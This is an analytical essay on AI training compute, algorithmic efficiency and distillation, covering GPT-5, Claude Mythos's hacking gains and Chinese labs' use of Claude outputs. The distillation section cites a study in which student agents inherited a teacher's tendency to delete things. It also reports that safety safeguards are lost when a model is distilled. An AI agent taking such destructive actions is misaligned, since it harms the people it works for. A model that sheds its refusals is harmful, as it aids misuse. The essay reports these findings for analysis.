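### Why GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less compute

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Each earlier generation of its GPT models had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, repeating that increase for GPT-5 would have required 10^27 FLOP of pre-training. Instead, OpenAI used less compute than it had for GPT-4.5, about a sixth as much by Epoch AI's estimates, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

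Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to a change in post-training. Until late 2024, most developers spent about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Developers then began using reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Tripling post-training compute now helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it took far less additional compute because the starting amount was so small.

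In an illustrative example from Epoch AI, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use the new methods to reach the same overall performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. But reinforcement learning on a larger model is slower and needs more compute for experiments, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model instead because it was short of time, compute for experiments and suitable training tasks.

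This is a clear case against ranking models by compute alone, but GPT-4.5's extra compute did improve it. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* extends the Llama 3 trend to GPT-4.5, which used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, and finds that it did about as well as the trend predicted or better. New methods then produced a larger improvement in GPT-5. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its general index rose by 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

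GPT-5 was not the only exception. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, although the compute used in the largest runs was growing fivefold every year. So compute is a decent guide to the relative capability of models from the same period if they differ by a factor of a hundred, but a poor one if they differ by only a factor of five.

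This case has two limits. Epoch AI counted only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Post-training also can't keep delivering gains for little extra compute. On one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at a hundredth of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and tripling it from then on would add much more to the total. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI's next generation of models to use more compute again.

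### How large the Mythos jump was

Anthropic tracks general ability with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI built to put scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. The index uses a method from exam design that estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability at the same time, so models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private.

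The best version of Mythos Preview scored 158.9, with a 95% range of 156.2 to 162.8. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, scored about 152.5. *How good is Mythos?* estimates that this put Mythos five to seven months ahead of the trend of earlier Claude models.

Anthropic also fitted one line to its models before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it. The later line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, depending on which model was used as the breakpoint. The range is wide because the fit uses only a few models and few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos precisely.

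The jump looks smaller when Mythos is compared with other companies' models. *How good is Mythos?* estimates Mythos's score on Epoch AI's public index and finds it one to two months ahead of the industry trend, or possibly not ahead at all. Earlier Claude models had trailed OpenAI's on that index, so part of the jump Anthropic measured was catching up. *Claude Mythos #3* counters that Mythos should be compared with other Claude models, because Claude models have persistent weaknesses on the index. That comparison is also better for judging the effect of compute, because Anthropic's methods and data probably changed less between its own models than they differ from OpenAI's.

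Estimates for hacking differ even more. *How good is Mythos?* pools several security tests and puts Mythos less than a month ahead of trend, while Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts it about seven months ahead. The choice of tests probably explains much of the gap. The pooled estimate includes CyberGym, where Mythos scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Epoch AI found that the clear advance was in turning a known flaw into a working attack. In Anthropic's first test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos succeeded reliably, and in a follow-up test it exploited four separate bugs while Opus 4.6 exploited one.

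### What caused it

Anthropic credits the gains it can identify to "human research, not AI assistance". The people involved told Anthropic in interviews that earlier models had given them no significant help. Anthropic has kept the details of the advance secret, though it told outside reviewers more, and it concedes that this is the evidence it is least able to support in public.

Anthropic's safety policy required it to check whether AI had begun to speed up AI development, so its statement contrasted human researchers with AI assistants and did not address research versus a bigger training run. Consistent with that statement, the human advance could have been either a better way to train a model of any size or whatever made a larger run work.

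In a passage quoted by *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Greenblatt expected the new generation of models to owe much to "scaling up and/or improving pretraining". There is some indirect evidence that Mythos was a larger model. Anthropic charged five times as much per token for it as for Opus 4.6, and staff found it slow to work with. But even a training run of 10^27 FLOP would not have exceeded the industry's trend, so Mythos could have been a sudden increase in compute only relative to Anthropic's earlier models.

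*Claude Mythos #3* attributes the jump in capability to both compute and research. In its explanation, Mythos is larger than the Opus models, and Anthropic had worked out how to make such a large model useful. GPT-4.5 suggests why that would take research, since OpenAI trained a very large model and then lacked the time or the methods to post-train it as thoroughly as a smaller one. If Anthropic solved that problem, neither compute nor research would have produced the jump alone, so the credit can't be divided between them.

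Later models fit this explanation fairly well. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which came out after Mythos Preview, stayed on the old trend. If the research had produced a trick that immediately improves any model, they should have jumped too, unless Anthropic had trained them too early to use it. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5, released in June, scored 161.3, about what the old rate of progress would give from the new, higher starting point. A move to a larger model would likely produce a single jump followed by ordinary progress, but so would a single research advance. The Mythos 5 score is therefore mainly evidence against the idea that AI had begun to accelerate its own development.

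Claude Opus 5 was the first Opus model to score above the old trend, and its score of 162.1 matched that of Mythos 5. Either the research had spread to this cheaper line of models, or Anthropic had started to use more compute for it. Anthropic has not published the figures that would show which.

*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), an openly speculative essay, argues that Mythos was so good at hacking in particular because of reinforcement learning aimed directly at cyberattacks. Hacking suits that method well. Developers can train a model on a vast supply of free software, and checking automatically whether an attack worked is far easier than inventing one. Anthropic already had the necessary test environments from its coding work and safety evaluations. The essay also cites the uneven gains, which were huge in security, large in coding and smaller elsewhere, whereas more pre-training usually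 improves everything by a modest amount.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, however, reports that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and that its skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Anthropic also says it "did not deliberately train" Opus 5 on such tasks. Opus 5 is therefore a test of how far general ability alone can go. The table gives its results on three security tests. In the Firefox test, a model starts from known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine and has to build an attack that reads a secret file. In ExploitBench, it has to build attacks on Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, and in CyScenarioBench, it has to carry out complete operations against simulated networks.

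| Model | Firefox: full attacks in 250 tries | ExploitBench: full attacks | CyScenarioBench: solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 2 | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 131 | 99 | 33.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 221 | 132 | 47.0% |

The large gains from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 suggest that a developer can unintentionally get most of the way to Mythos's capabilities while trying to build a model that is better at programming. That makes Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview more believable. It also means that leaving out security training offers little protection.

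But Mythos 5 did much better than Opus 5 at building attacks, although the two were level on the general index, about equally good at finding flaws, and about equally successful on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks. Something the index doesn't capture must explain the difference. Mythos 5 may be a larger model, for example, or may have had more practice on tasks close to exploitation. Anthropic hasn't said which.

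If size explains the remaining difference, a rival trying to catch up needs a training run somewhere near the size of Mythos's. If practice explains it, *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* is probably right that the real obstacles are training environments and worked examples, which a rival could add to an existing open-weight model.

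## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Even if a rival needs a training run as large as Mythos's today, a smaller one will eventually be enough, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. How fast the requirement falls is very uncertain. Published estimates of the annual reduction range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold, with several between threefold and tenfold. Even within that narrower range, the difference is large after two years, when the compute needed would fall to a ninth at the threefold rate and a hundredth at the tenfold rate.

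### The estimate from 2012 to 2023

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. If a new method matches an old one's score with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Despite the name, most estimates also count gains from better training data.

The most quoted figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted standard samples of text. They then adjusted the Chinchilla formula so that each parameter and training token counted for more in later years. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two improvements multiply. For example, if the value of a parameter and the value of a token each doubled every 16.8 months, the value of compute would double every 8.4 months.

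"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" gives a central estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold fall each year, which people usually round to threefold. The estimate covers only pre-training, and only up to 2023.

The method cannot easily separate the effect of better algorithms from that of bigger budgets, since algorithms improved and budgets grew over the same years. It also assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, who led the study, concedes that this assumption is clearly false. He cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting it could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

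### Newer estimates and why they disagree

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to put 179 models on one scale. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained each family in several sizes with the same recipe. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 points within a family. Better methods added 0.297 points a year to the leading models, beyond what their extra compute explained. So the annual saving was:

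e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This sixfold figure depends heavily on just twelve Llama models. The Llama 2 family gives a fourfold saving and the Llama 3.1 family a twentyfold one. The full range runs from no saving to a fiftyfold saving.

Aaron Scher used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them, and drew a line through them. The compute needed falls sixteenfold a year on the median line, and about sixtyfold a year on a weighted average.

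The individual lines show the required compute falling by anywhere from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest begins with Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band about a week later with far less, but a tenfold improvement in methods in that week is implausible. A commenter suspected that models with unusually high compute use drove the whole result. Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, which lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at sixteenfold, and the commenter withdrew the objection. The commenter also noted that developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data, and these points still stand. Scher's overall guess is twentyfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

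One pair of models makes such a high rate easier to believe. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, using about a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model wrote much longer answers, so it took more compute to run, which offset part of the saving in training.

Scher measured catch-up, meaning how quickly others can repeat what a leading model has already done. Catch-up should be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's outputs (distillation). Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled. For concerns about dangerous abilities spreading, catch-up matters more than frontier progress, whatever method followers use.

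Low estimates tend to come from small experiments. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP using every combination of public model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Over those years, better data alone cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 12, and better model recipes alone cut it by a factor of 3.7. The newest recipe and dataset together cut it by a factor of about 15, or only 1.57 a year. The experiment left out synthetic text, post-training and anything that helps only in larger models.

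Prices offer another check. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the cost of running open-weight models at a given benchmark score and found that, after removing the effect of cheaper chips, it fell about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that this is close to the older pre-training estimate and to Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the price figure is for running models and the pre-training estimate is for training them.

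Ho's best guess in February 2026 was that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, counting post-training, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says the estimate might change from one day to the next. I would not put the yearly fall in compute needed to match an existing capability below threefold, but the data can't distinguish fivefold from twentyfold.

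### Progress that favoured large runs

All these estimates give a single rate, as if a better method saved the same share of compute in every training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the share saved by the biggest advances before 2023 probably varied between runs.

Researchers tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho's 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They retrained small models with individual improvements removed, such as newer ways of adjusting weights or marking the position of words. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it 7.9-fold compared with the older design, although multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7-fold. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the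 total for small models stayed below a hundredfold.

The rest of the gain seems to depend on size. The team compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, the older design that they displaced after 2017. They trained both at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers. To reach an easy target, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times less. The gap kept widening as the models grew. Extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the team's benchmark for a notable model of 2023, the switch to transformers saves 352-fold. The Chinchilla advice on balancing parameters and data saves another 3.7-fold at that size, and the remaining inventions save 2.6-fold:

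352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

At 10^16 FLOP the total may have been only about twentyfold, which is less than the improvement in chips over a decade.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case of this with a formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the best algorithms and T is training compute. When A rises from 100 to 1,000, C stays at 10,000 for a developer with T = 100, but rises from 100,000 to 1,000,000 for a developer with T = 1,000.

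The study's main weakness is how far it extrapolates. Its LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 352-fold figure extends a trend across five orders of magnitude, and a slightly different slope would change that figure a lot. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an earlier version of the study accounted for 6,930-fold in total, about twice the current 3,360. Ho's 2024 study also tested formulas in which the benefit of scale changes over time. They fitted the data almost as well as the one it chose, so the historical record doesn't settle which formula is right.

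The study also ends in 2023 and includes no experiments on data. Ho points out that models improved a good deal in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Causation may also run the other way, with researchers developing methods that suit large runs because their budgets were growing, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests. If budgets stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that suit smaller runs.

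### What this means for a small budget

Despite this finding, a modest lab with 10^24 FLOP gets the full benefit of transformers. It has far more compute than the typical notable model used in 2023, whereas Gundlach and colleagues' small runs used around 10^16 FLOP. The lab might miss newer methods that help only above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. It would also struggle to discover such a method itself, because the method could look useless in every experiment the lab has enough compute to run, so it would have to copy a larger developer.

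Better data may help small models more than large ones. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to spare, so it gains a lot from carefully chosen text, while a large one can absorb almost anything. Much of this carefully chosen text is public. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also found the largest reductions in compute below the frontier. The compute needed for modest levels of ability fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it studied. Progress at the frontier came mainly from using nearly 5,000 times more compute, with improvements in shared methods contributing only a factor of 7.5.

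The same study found that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to get the same result. A skilled team with 10^25 FLOP could therefore match an unskilled one with several times 10^26. Skill can reduce the compute a small lab needs by as much as several years of general progress would.

### From 10^27 to 10^25 FLOP

If efficiency rises by a constant factor r each year, a capability that took C₀ FLOP at first takes this much after t years:

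C = C₀ ÷ r^t

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, it drops from C₀ to C in t = log(C₀ ÷ C) ÷ log r years. Suppose a capability first appears in a training run of 10^27 FLOP, the round upper figure for Mythos. With r = 3, the requirement falls to 10^25 FLOP after log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years. With r = 10, it takes two years.

| Source of the rate | Fall per year | Years from 10^27 to 10^25 FLOP |
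|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57-fold | 10.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 6.2 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), rounded | 3-fold | 4.2 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 2.0 |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | 1.7 |
| Scher, weighted average | 57-fold | 1.1 |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year from February 2026, when Mythos was first in use, a model with Mythos's general ability would take 10^25 FLOP to train by early 2028. If it falls threefold a year, that would happen by spring 2030. If the original run took only 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the dates would be late 2027 and autumn 2029.

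The formula becomes unreliable when extrapolated far. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the formula predicts that in twenty years, training a model as capable as Mythos will take 10^7 FLOP, about as much as a model with five million parameters uses to process one token. There must be some minimum, but nobody knows what it is. The rate may also differ between runs of 10^27 FLOP and the smaller runs behind the estimates, and between hacking and an average of many benchmarks.

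The formula also leaves out the follower's staff, its experiments and any larger models that generated its training text. A model that takes little compute to train may also need more inference compute to do the same work, as Qwen3 did.

Cheaper chips also help the follower. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a finding that the computing speed available per dollar doubled about every two years. At that pace, it would rise more than fourfold in 4.2 years. At the rental prices assumed earlier, a run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $1.4 billion. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, the same capability would cost $14 million after 4.2 years at today's prices, or a little over $3 million if chips also became cheaper at that pace.

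### Why leaders can stay ahead as followers catch up

Pilz and colleagues combine cheaper chips and better methods into one quantity, the performance a dollar of training buys. As it rises, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it (the *access effect*). In 2017, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000, and by 2021 it cost $5. A given budget also buys more performance, so the largest spenders move on to things nobody could do before (the *performance effect*). A dangerous ability would then usually appear first at a leading developer, later at a mid-sized company, and eventually come within reach of an individual.

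Whether the access effect eventually wipes out the leaders' advantage depends on how budgets grow. Suppose a follower has a hundredth of the leader's compute and learns every new method at once. If efficiency rises tenfold a year and both budgets stay flat, the follower stays exactly two years behind. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. If the leader keeps that up and the follower's budget stays flat, the follower still matches the leader's present ability in two years, but it needs about seven years from now to match what the leader will achieve in three. The follower eventually reaches every level the leader has reached, but with a growing delay.

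Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, expect models to converge because extra compute brings diminishing returns. Under the Chinchilla formula, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute has roughly twice the reducible loss, say 0.40 against 0.20. If efficiency then rises a hundredfold for both, the figures fall to about 0.20 and 0.10. The gap in loss halves even though the follower still has a hundredth of the leader's compute.

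Even as the gap in loss narrows, a small lead can still matter in a contest against an opponent. In hacking, for example, a slightly better model may find a flaw before the other side does. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to keep their advantage longest in such contests, and followers to catch up fully only where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, where accuracy passed 99% two decades ago.

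Secrecy also slows developers who are trying to catch up. The estimates above assume that good methods spread, but leading developers now publish little about theirs. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) accepts that this could slow catch-up substantially, but argues that small developers still gain in the long run if some progress is shared.

So the access effect limits how much safety the leaders' advantage can provide, though it doesn't cancel the performance effect. A model that can break into hospital networks is just as harmful when a better model exists elsewhere, unless someone has already used the better model to repair the networks. Pilz and colleagues recommend using the delay this way, but warn that it may not work in biology, where a strong model may fail to find a cure for something a weaker model helped design.

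### What a budget buys in 2026

SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, gives an unusually clear example of a modest run. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 33 billion active parameters, trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (33 × 10^9) × (8.5 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is roughly half the pre-training compute of Kimi K2, and 300 to 600 times less than the estimates for Mythos. The company planned to train the model on 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days, or 860,000 chip-hours. At an assumed three dollars per chip-hour, that would cost $2.6 million.

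The previous version, A.X K1, had the same number of active parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens. A.X K2 used about 15% less compute and scored higher on every benchmark compared, in some cases by more than 30 percentage points. SK Telecom attributes the improvement to its data. The company had 16.2 trillion tokens available, ranked documents by educational value and difficulty, and saved the hardest for the later stages of training. Some of the text came from stronger open-weight models, and the figure of 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP for A.X K2 doesn't include those models' compute.

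The table compares this model with three others. The costs are for the round-number compute budgets in the first column, and assume H100 chips at two dollars an hour and 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers. They cover only the final training run.

| Training compute | Approximate cost | A real model near that size | What tests found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | $140,000 | OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (about 3 × 10^23) | Far better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad exam, with the same compute |
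| 10^24 FLOP | $1.4 million | A.X K2 (1.7 × 10^24) | Ahead of the leading open-weight models in SK Telecom's comparison on two maths tests and a test of tool use |
| 10^25 FLOP | $14 million | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (3.8 × 10^24) | 65.9 on the index that Scher used, where GPT-4 scored 21.5 |
| 10^26 FLOP | $140 million | GPT-5 (about 6 × 10^25) | Can do tasks that take people about three hours, against four minutes for GPT-4, by Ho, Denain and colleagues' conversion |

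Only A.X K2 dates from 2026. The other three came out in August and September 2025, so the same money should buy more now. In 2023, GPT-4 became the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek scored three times as high as GPT-4 on the index with less than half the compute. Scher predicted that by the end of September 2026 a model would match DeepSeek's score with about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, in a run costing under $300,000. Scher's 80% range went up to 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than A.X K2 used.

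None of these tests measures hacking. An October 2026 comparison on Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. At most of the rates above, a lab with a hundredth of the compute would take longer than that to catch up. Either the developers of the best open-weight models used much more training compute than A.X K2's developer did, or they had help that isn't counted in their own training compute.

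## Gaining capability without a large training run

A developer can benefit from other people's compute by training its model on a stronger model's answers or by starting from weights that another company has published. It can also use more compute each time the model runs, which isn't counted as training compute. With any of these methods, a developer on a modest budget can end up with a much better model than its own training FLOP would suggest. But they all depend on a model that is already good, which somebody had to pay to train.

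### Distillation

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match a larger model's probabilities for each possible next token. As Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, the word now usually means training a model on text written by a stronger one. The developer collects questions and has the stronger model (the teacher) answer them, preferably with its reasoning written out. The developer then discards answers that fail a check and trains the weaker model (the student) to predict the remaining answers token by token.

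This usually takes much less compute than reinforcement learning, because the student doesn't have to discover how to solve a problem. In reinforcement learning, a model that fails every attempt at a problem doesn't learn what would have worked, whereas the student sees a worked solution each time.

DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on the reasoning model R1. It started with two copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. It trained one on 800,000 examples generated with R1, and the other by reinforcement learning on maths, coding and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. The distilled copy did better on all four tests.

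| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (easier maths problems) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

DeepSeek's settings give a rough idea of the cost. Each step of reinforcement learning used 512 attempts, so the model had to write more than five million answers and then learn from them. For distillation, DeepSeek went through the 800,000 examples two or three times. Even if every example had the maximum length of 32,768 tokens, three passes would come to 7.9 × 10^10 tokens:

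6 × (32 × 10^9) × (7.9 × 10^10) ≈ 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The real figure must be lower, since most answers are shorter. R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. So the student acquired most of R1's maths ability with less than half a percent of the compute used to pre-train R1's base model. This excludes the student's own pre-training, which Alibaba had paid for.

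Other comparisons show a smaller gap between distillation and reinforcement learning. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) averages DeepSeek's four scores to 71.55 for distillation and 58.45 for reinforcement learning, but reports that the French company Mistral found a gap of under two points with a 24-billion-parameter model, 60.71 against 58.91. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a different model trained by reinforcement learning from the same Qwen base averaged 93.6%, slightly ahead of the R1 student's 91.4%. Reinforcement learning can evidently match distillation in a small model if the developer does it well, so distillation's more dependable advantage is that it takes little compute.

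### What a student learns from its teacher

Distillation works well for step-by-step reasoning, and less well for knowledge that a small student is too small to store. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the AIME maths exam, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 9.3%. But GPT-4o did better on graduate-level science, scoring 49.9% to the student's 33.8%, and scored about twice as high in programming.

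A student model can also be too weak to benefit much from stronger models' reasoning on hard problems. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on worked solutions from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training on only the questions and final answers raised it to just 3%, so nearly all of the gain came from the reasoning. On MATH, a harder set, the same student reached only 12% to 16% with the worked solutions, compared with 11% with only questions and answers.

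Student models also pick up their teachers' habits. In one test in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a student trained by a teacher that tended to delete things did the same in 35.5% of cases, compared with 1.2% without that training. The effect ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three repeats of the training.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Claude's protections against misuse don't carry over to models distilled from it. Anthropic publishes no data for this, but the mechanism is simple. A distilled model learns from the examples its developer keeps, and a developer who wants useful answers has little reason to keep refusals. Some safeguards also run outside the original model, as separate programs that check requests, and a distilled model can't learn those from the original model's text.

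More worryingly, Anthropic says in the same report that its own research found a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contain little on those subjects. It again gives no numbers. The claim fits Anthropic's finding that Opus 5 became good at attacking software without deliberate training for it, but none of the published experiments above measured hacking.

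### The distillation of Claude in 2026

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude to train a competing model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese labs of using Claude this way on a large scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. By September the numbers were much larger, and Anthropic named seven labs and gave totals for five of them.

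| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Alibaba's total is almost 190 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its student models, but an exchange isn't the same as a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected, and also had Claude grade answers and write practice tasks. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training software. Some of these uses are closer to research assistance than to copying a model.

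The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with these labs and campaigns for export controls. According to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), China's commerce ministry has said that American officials' accusations of industrial-scale distillation have no basis in fact or law. Anthropic's counts are probably sound, because it can see the traffic on its own service, but it knows less about how that traffic affected the other labs' models.

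Sources disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese labs. Anthropic argues that their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) acknowledges that training on a frontier model's text gives a student model a very good start at reasoning, but argues that the effect is oversold and that these labs probably would not slow down much without it.

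DeepSeek's experiments partly support the sceptics. An early version of R1 reached 77.9% on AIME by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions from a teacher. Its base model had read web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1 may have learned from them indirectly. To rule that out, DeepSeek repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released before any reasoning model existed. After this training, it scored 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for the ordinary version. Reasoning can therefore develop without a reasoning model to copy, but the experiment doesn't show how much slower the labs would have been in 2026 without one.

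Anthropic also argues that distillation on this scale needs advanced chips, and that export controls therefore limit it too. But the training step itself needs few chips. If Alibaba had trained a model with 32 billion active parameters on all 151 million exchanges, at 5,000 tokens each, it would have needed about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 47 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Exchanges ten times as long would have required 470 H100s. Anthropic's argument is stronger for the rest of the process, since a lab also has to pre-train a good student model and usually follows distillation with reinforcement learning.

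A lab may not need to distill from Claude. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers. A developer can run those models on its own chips, where no other company can count the exchanges.

### Starting from published weights

A developer who downloads an open-weight model gets the result of its training run without paying for the compute, and pays only for any further training.

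R1 shows how small that addition can be. DeepSeek made it by further training DeepSeek-V3's base model, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this took 147,000 H800 chip-hours, or $294,000 at two dollars an hour. If the chips sustained 40% of their top speed, that was about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 6% of the compute used to pre-train the base model. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and had a programming-contest rating of 2029, compared with 39.2% and 1134 for the ordinary chat model DeepSeek had made from the same base.

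The base model's weights are public, so another company with DeepSeek's know-how could have produced R1 for about $294,000, plus the cost of its own failed experiments, which that figure excludes. The gain was also narrow. On a test of repairing real software, R1 scored 49.2% against the chat model's 42.0%. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because checking each attempt takes so long.

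By August 2026, outsiders were doing this kind of training on far larger models. Applied Compute, a company that trains custom agents for its customers, added support for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot with almost three trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) reports that the company tested its system by training a coding agent on a long, difficult task. Within a day, after 50 steps, the agent matched the performance that a model of about 300 billion parameters had taken several days to reach.

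If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as Kimi K2, its pre-training took about 10^25 FLOP. Applied Compute hasn't published how many chips it used, but even a thousand chips that each sustained 10^15 FLOP per second would have done less than 9 × 10^22 FLOP in a day. Under these assumptions, Applied Compute could adapt a very large model with less than 1% of the compute used to pre-train it.

This is a vendor's account of its own product on a coding task, and it includes no scores. The vendor also observes that larger models tend to improve faster on new tasks. If that holds generally, a big pre-training run also makes later training more productive, and whoever publishes the weights passes on that advantage.

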